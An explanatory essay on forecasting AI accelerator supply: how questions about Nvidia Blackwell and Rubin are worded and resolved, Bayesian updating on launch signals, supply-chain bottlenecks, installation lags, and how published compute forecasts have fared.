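The answer can also depend on the customer. *Nvidia vows to ship Blackwell GPUs this year* (Tom's Hardware, March 2024) reported that Nvidia expected to bring Blackwell to market in 2024, while Meta, one of its largest customers, didn't expect to get any before 2025. Both could be right, so the question of when Blackwell would "arrive" had two defensible answers.

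### Questions on forecasting sites

The question *When will TSMC's first Arizona fab open?* on Manifold, a prediction market where users write their own questions, was poorly worded. It was to resolve on the date of an opening ceremony or, if there was none, when news reports said that production had begun. One user cited an Axios report that production had started in 2024 and thought the question had already resolved, though TSMC's own target was the first half of 2025. The question's author had expected a ceremony and hadn't said whether "production" meant test wafers or wafers for sale.

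RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Of the following companies, which will start volume production* (2022) asked whether Intel, Samsung and TSMC would start volume production at 3 nanometres or below by September 2023. It defined volume production more carefully, excluding "trial" and "low volume" production, but it set no minimum number of wafers and relied on the companies' own information. A company could therefore still settle the answer by how it described its production. The question resolved yes for Samsung and TSMC. The archive lists a final crowd forecast of 0% for both, probably because of how the site handled answers that had already come true.

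Manifold's *When will Nvidia's GH200 "Grace Hopper" superchip be released* counted the GH200, a module that joins a Hopper GPU to a central processor, as released when the first commercially sold units shipped. This avoids relying on Nvidia's May 2023 announcement that the GH200 was "in full production" (NVIDIA, 2023). However, the question named no source for the shipping date, and a single shipped unit would have met the criterion.

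Manifold's *AI chip to 1 GW in 100 days before 2032?* measures the time from a chip's first fully working silicon until 1 gigawatt of that chip is installed in operational clusters, so chips sitting in warehouses don't count. Rubin would have missed the 100-day limit by a wide margin, because more than 250 days passed between Nvidia's November 2025 statement that it had Rubin silicon and the first production shipments. The weakness of this measure is that someone has to estimate the installed capacity from shipments, leaks and data-centre reports.

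The best model for a dated forecast of hardware supply is Good Judgment Open's *What will be NVIDIA's total revenue in the third quarter* (2025), although it asks about revenue rather than chips. The question named the Nvidia document that would decide the answer and the day Nvidia was due to publish it. Nvidia reported $57.0 billion, so the question closed unambiguously in the range of $56–58 billion.

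A question about Rubin, written in January 2026, could combine that approach with a threshold for volume:

**Will Nvidia's revenue from products containing Rubin GPUs be at least $5 billion in its fiscal quarter ending 25 October 2026?** The answer comes from Nvidia's results release, financial commentary, earnings call or quarterly filing for that quarter. If Nvidia gives only a percentage, the revenue is calculated by multiplying that percentage by the reported revenue of the category it refers to. If Nvidia gives neither a dollar figure nor a percentage by 31 December 2026, the answer is no. Statements that Rubin is "in production", "in full production" or "ramping" don't count either way.

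The threshold is high enough to exclude samples. Nvidia shipped about 13,000 Blackwell samples, which would be worth only around $0.5 billion at $40,000 each. The third rule is better than cancelling the question, because Nvidia has the most reason to stay silent when a chip is late.

### A prior and likelihood ratios

The forecast starts from a prior, the probability before considering the latest signals. Each signal then changes the odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

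new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if the answer is yes ÷ probability of the signal if it is no

A signal can be accurate and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Nvidia Q2* (Kindig, 2024) tracked TSMC's high-performance computing revenue and the growth of liquid cooling at the server maker Super Micro, and took the cooling as a sign that Blackwell would ship by the fourth quarter. Blackwell did ship then, but TSMC's revenue would have grown with Hopper alone, and data centres would have bought cooling equipment in advance even if Blackwell had been three months late.

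Blackwell's timing can supply the prior for Rubin. Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion in about eight weeks. If weekly sales rise steadily from zero, cumulative revenue grows with the square of time, so the first $5 billion takes 8 × √(5 ÷ 11), or about 5.4 weeks. At that pace, Rubin would have to start shipping by about 17 September 2026 to reach $5 billion by late October.

Blackwell took four to seven months to go from samples to production shipments, and in January 2026 Nvidia hadn't yet sent Rubin samples to customers. Suppose Nvidia was equally likely to send them at the end of February, March or April, and that every gap from four to seven months was equally likely. The chance that production shipments start by 17 September is then 88% if samples go out in February, 52% if in March and 19% if in April. The average is 53%, which the example below rounds to 50%, or odds of 1.

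The signals in the table are real, but the probabilities in the "If yes" and "If no" columns are invented for illustration.

| Signal | If yes | If no | Ratio | Probability of yes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prior* | | | | *50%* |
| 2025: Huang expects to deliver Rubin in about the third quarter | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| December 2025: SK Hynix reportedly delays HBM4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 55% |
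| January 2026: "full production" | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.1 | **57%** |
| Late February: first customer samples | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 80% |
| Late February: Kress repeats "second half" | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.2 | **83%** (March view) |
| April: TrendForce warns of delay risks | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 77% |
| 31 May: Nvidia dates production shipments to the fall | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 53% |
| June: all three memory suppliers qualify | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 62% |
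| Mid-2026: reports of shipments in July or August | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 71% |
| July: analysts report technical problems | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | **67%** (early August view) |
| 26 August: Nvidia is shipping and forecasts about $20 billion | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | **99%** (late August view) |

The answer was yes, since Nvidia reported nearly $20 billion.

In January, Nvidia's claim of "full production" moves the forecast by only two percentage points, because the company had used the same words for Blackwell before Blackwell was delayed. Huang's date, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch* (2025), was more specific but deserves only a little more weight, because he had also named quarters for Blackwell and missed them.

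By March the samples had changed the forecast more than all the earlier evidence had. In the gap model, samples go out in February in 55% of the cases where the answer is yes and 9% of the cases where it is no, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. The table uses 3 because the model is based on a single earlier chip. The technology site 3DTested reported the samples along with Kress's promise of production shipments in the second half of the year. That promise adds little, because a first shipment in November would have kept it but left too little time to reach $5 billion.

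Good evidence can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Nvidia's May release dated production shipments to the fall, which begins in late September, slightly too late for the threshold. A forecaster was right to become less confident, but Nvidia then shipped about seven weeks early. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors, First Shipments Rolling Out In July*, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin AI servers to ship to customers by August this year* were closer to the actual date. By contrast, Webull's *Jensen Huang Denied Delay Reports for Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI Systems* relayed warnings from the bank KeyBanc and from SemiAnalysis about heat, memory qualification and networking parts. Huang had announced in June that all the memory suppliers had qualified, which weakened the concern about memory.

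The August revenue forecast is stronger evidence than all the other signals combined. Once it was out, Nvidia would have had to miss its own forecast by three-quarters for the answer to be no, with a third of the quarter already over. But the August forecast came only two months before the quarter ended, while the March forecast of 83% came almost eight months before.

With a prior of 35% instead of 50%, the forecast would be 42% in January, 72% in March, 52% in early August and 98% at the end of August. The prior therefore matters a lot for an early forecast but hardly at all once shipments begin.

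### Signals that share a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each signal adds new information. In August 2024 many outlets reported that Blackwell would be late, but much of the coverage repeated one article in The Information. TechPowerUp, for example, relayed that article's account along with Nvidia's reply, and later added a detail from another outlet about which part of the chip was at fault.

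Suppose a forecaster gave Blackwell an 80% chance of being on schedule, or odds of 4 to 1, and a well-sourced delay report has a likelihood ratio of ¼. One report would lower the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Counting three versions of the same story as separate reports would lower them to 1 to 16, or about 6%, even though the second and third versions added no new evidence.

When two signals only partly overlap, the forecaster should ask how probable the second is *given the first*. Huang's "full production" remark gets a ratio of 1.1 in the Rubin table partly because he had already said Rubin was on track. NVIDIA's (2026) release launching the six-chip Rubin platform came out on the same day as that remark, so it gets no row of its own. The reports of shipments in July and August share a row because both appeared on Wccftech.

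### The scarcest input

Signals about different parts of the supply chain also can't simply be added up or averaged, because each accelerator needs every part:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic, packaging, memory, rack assembly), each measured in accelerators

Suppose that in one quarter there is enough logic for 3 million accelerators, packaging for 2 million, memory for 1.6 million and rack assembly for 1.8 million. Memory limits output to 1.6 million accelerators in working systems, so a forecast that averaged the four figures, at 2.1 million, would be too high. A 20% increase in packaging would not change output. A 20% increase in memory would raise it only to 1.8 million, because rack assembly would then be the limit.

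Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were the scarce parts in 2025, so news of extra logic wafers would have been weak evidence of more accelerators that year.

The inputs also have to belong to the same chips, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) dates each part by when the manufacturer used it. For example, chips sold from October to December depend on packaging capacity from early August to early November, so packaging lines that open in December don't add to those sales.

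If four parts each have a 90% chance of being on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four are on time is only about 66%. A forecaster who thinks each part will probably be on time can therefore easily be too confident about the date for the whole product.

### What a misread stage does to a compute forecast

In January 2026 S&P Global noted that there were questions about how Vera Rubin, then "in production", would affect Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Rubin sales began in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, so a reader who took "in production" to mean volume shipments would have expected them two quarters too early.

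A simple model shows the effect of that two-quarter error. In it, Nvidia sells 2 million accelerators every quarter, each Rubin replaces one Blackwell, and Rubin's output in successive quarters is 0.3, 0.8, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9 and 2 million. These output figures are illustrative, but the first has some support. Tom's Hardware calculated that $20 billion would buy 183,500 to 286,100 Rubins if Nvidia sold only complete racks at $5 million to $7.8 million each. The true number should be higher because Nvidia also sells Rubins in other forms.

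The model uses the computing-power projections in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the number of calculations per second that Nvidia's H100 can do. A Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e and a Rubin as 6. Quarter 1 is the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

| Quarter | Rubins sold to date, correct start | Start dated two quarters early | Early start and no ramp | Total compute overstated by early start |
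|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 million | 2 million | 21% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 million | 4 million | 39% |
| 3 | 0.3 million | 2.4 million | 6 million | 46% |
| 4 | 1.1 million | 4.1 million | 8 million | 44% |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 6.0 million | 10 million | 38% |
| 6 | 4.1 million | 8.0 million | 12 million | 31% |

The last column compares the total compute of all accelerators sold since the start of quarter 1, including Blackwells. The error in total compute is much smaller than in the number of Rubins because factories keep making Blackwells until Rubin is ready. At the end of quarter 3, the early forecast is eight times too high for Rubins but only 46% too high for compute. Nvidia announced a larger gain for Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic, 3.3 times Blackwell. With that ratio, the compute error would peak at about 72%.

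The percentage shrinks later because total sales keep growing, but the gap in chips levels off at 4 million Rubins, or two quarters of full output. The last Rubin column shows a second mistake, assuming full output from the first quarter. Together the two mistakes would double the estimate of compute sold by the end of quarter 4.

Alderson made a similar error in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, assuming that Nvidia's mix in 2026 would be 70% Rubin and 30% Blackwell. TrendForce's April forecast put Rubin at 22% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments. With the same performance figures, the average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 would provide about 5.0 H100e of compute under Alderson's mix and 3.3 under TrendForce's. Alderson's assumption therefore overstates Nvidia's new compute for the year by about 50%, and by more if Rubin's share ends up below 22%.

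### From shipment to working capacity

Accelerators can't be used until they are installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The delay between Nvidia's sale and first use can be longer, because the sale may come before the cloud company receives the chips.

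Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start working 0.5 to 2 quarters after Nvidia records the revenue, with a median of about one quarter. The length of this delay makes a large difference when sales grow quickly. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, but only about 12 million if it was two.

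The installation delay matters even more for a new generation, because nearly all of its chips were sold recently. In the ramp model, Nvidia has sold 1.1 million Rubins by the end of the second quarter of shipments. If installation takes one quarter, only 0.3 million of them are running at that point.

The first racks can also take longer than the average. In 2024 TweakTown's *NVIDIA starts sampling next-gen Blackwell AI GPUs* forecast that Blackwell racks would ship in small quantities in the fourth quarter and in large quantities throughout 2025. By December, TrendForce expected shipments to peak only in mid-2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia may postpone volume ramp-up of Blackwell machines* (2024) described as a delay of nearly half a year. Rubin seems to have been faster, since Nvidia's largest cloud customers needed only about a month to start using the systems. A lag of one quarter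 may now be too long for those customers, though it still seems reasonable for the whole market.

The assumed delay can also change an estimate of how much compute a company has. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, but not which chips it added. Epoch AI estimates that a Hopper uses 1,453 watts of capacity and provides 1 H100e of compute, while a Blackwell uses 2,090 watts and provides 2.53 H100e. The extra 1.3 gigawatts would hold about 0.9 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers and 1.6 million if all were Blackwells. A longer assumed delay implies more Hoppers, because Blackwell went on sale only around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI's total is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

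### How published compute forecasts have fared

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when the designer delivers them, whether or not they are running. It mostly derives past sales from company results, so a misleading announcement can't move its dates by two quarters. However, it converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales are constant within each fiscal quarter. For Blackwell's first quarter, from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, this would put 71% of the $11.0 billion in sales in 2024. Since shipments began in early December, the true share was probably less than half. The error is only weeks, but it affects the period when a new generation's sales are growing fastest.

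Dean's April 2025 forecast predicted that Rubin would enter mass production in late 2026 and reach peak use in 2027–28. The first date was about right, or slightly late, since Rubin had brought in almost $20 billion by 25 October 2026. It's too early to check the second, but separating the two dates helped the forecast avoid the ramp model's mistake. Dean's figures put most of Rubin's effect on the average chip in 2027, not 2026.

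Dean predicted the total stock of compute by multiplying two growth rates. Chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, and production, limited by packaging and memory, would grow 1.65 times, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. The table compares the resulting stock with Epoch AI's estimates. The 2026 values for Epoch AI are extrapolated from sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, using the growth in quarterly sales reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 2.5 times a year.

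| H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast of available compute | 18 million | 40 million |
| Epoch AI, sold | 20 million | about 49 million |
| Epoch AI, running after one quarter | 16 million | about 39 million |
| Epoch AI, running after two quarters | 12 million | about 31 million |

Dean's April 2025 forecast gave totals impressively close to the amount running with a one-quarter delay, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, while Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies about 6.7 million. Dean then expected slower growth than occurred.

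The match also doesn't mean that Dean modelled installation, because the forecast adds all 60 million H100e produced in 2027 to the 40 million already available, for a total of 100 million. If production grows steadily through the year, about 20 million of the 60 million would be made in the last quarter. With a one-quarter installation delay, only about 80 million H100e would be running at the end of 2027.

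Some of Dean's other assumptions now look less reliable. Dean thought logic wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028, but in 2026 TSMC expected supply to stay very tight through 2027. Dean also expected an "Ultra" version of Rubin to be in peak use in 2027, which would be too early if the rumoured delay of the Kyber rack to 2028 is true.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on the AI 2027 figures for its projections of global compute, so its agreement with them isn't independent confirmation.

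Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) covers the same period, with answers ranging from 15 million to 200 million. A forecaster who accepted all of Dean's production figures could still answer 100 million or 80 million, depending on whether "capacity" includes chips waiting for installation.
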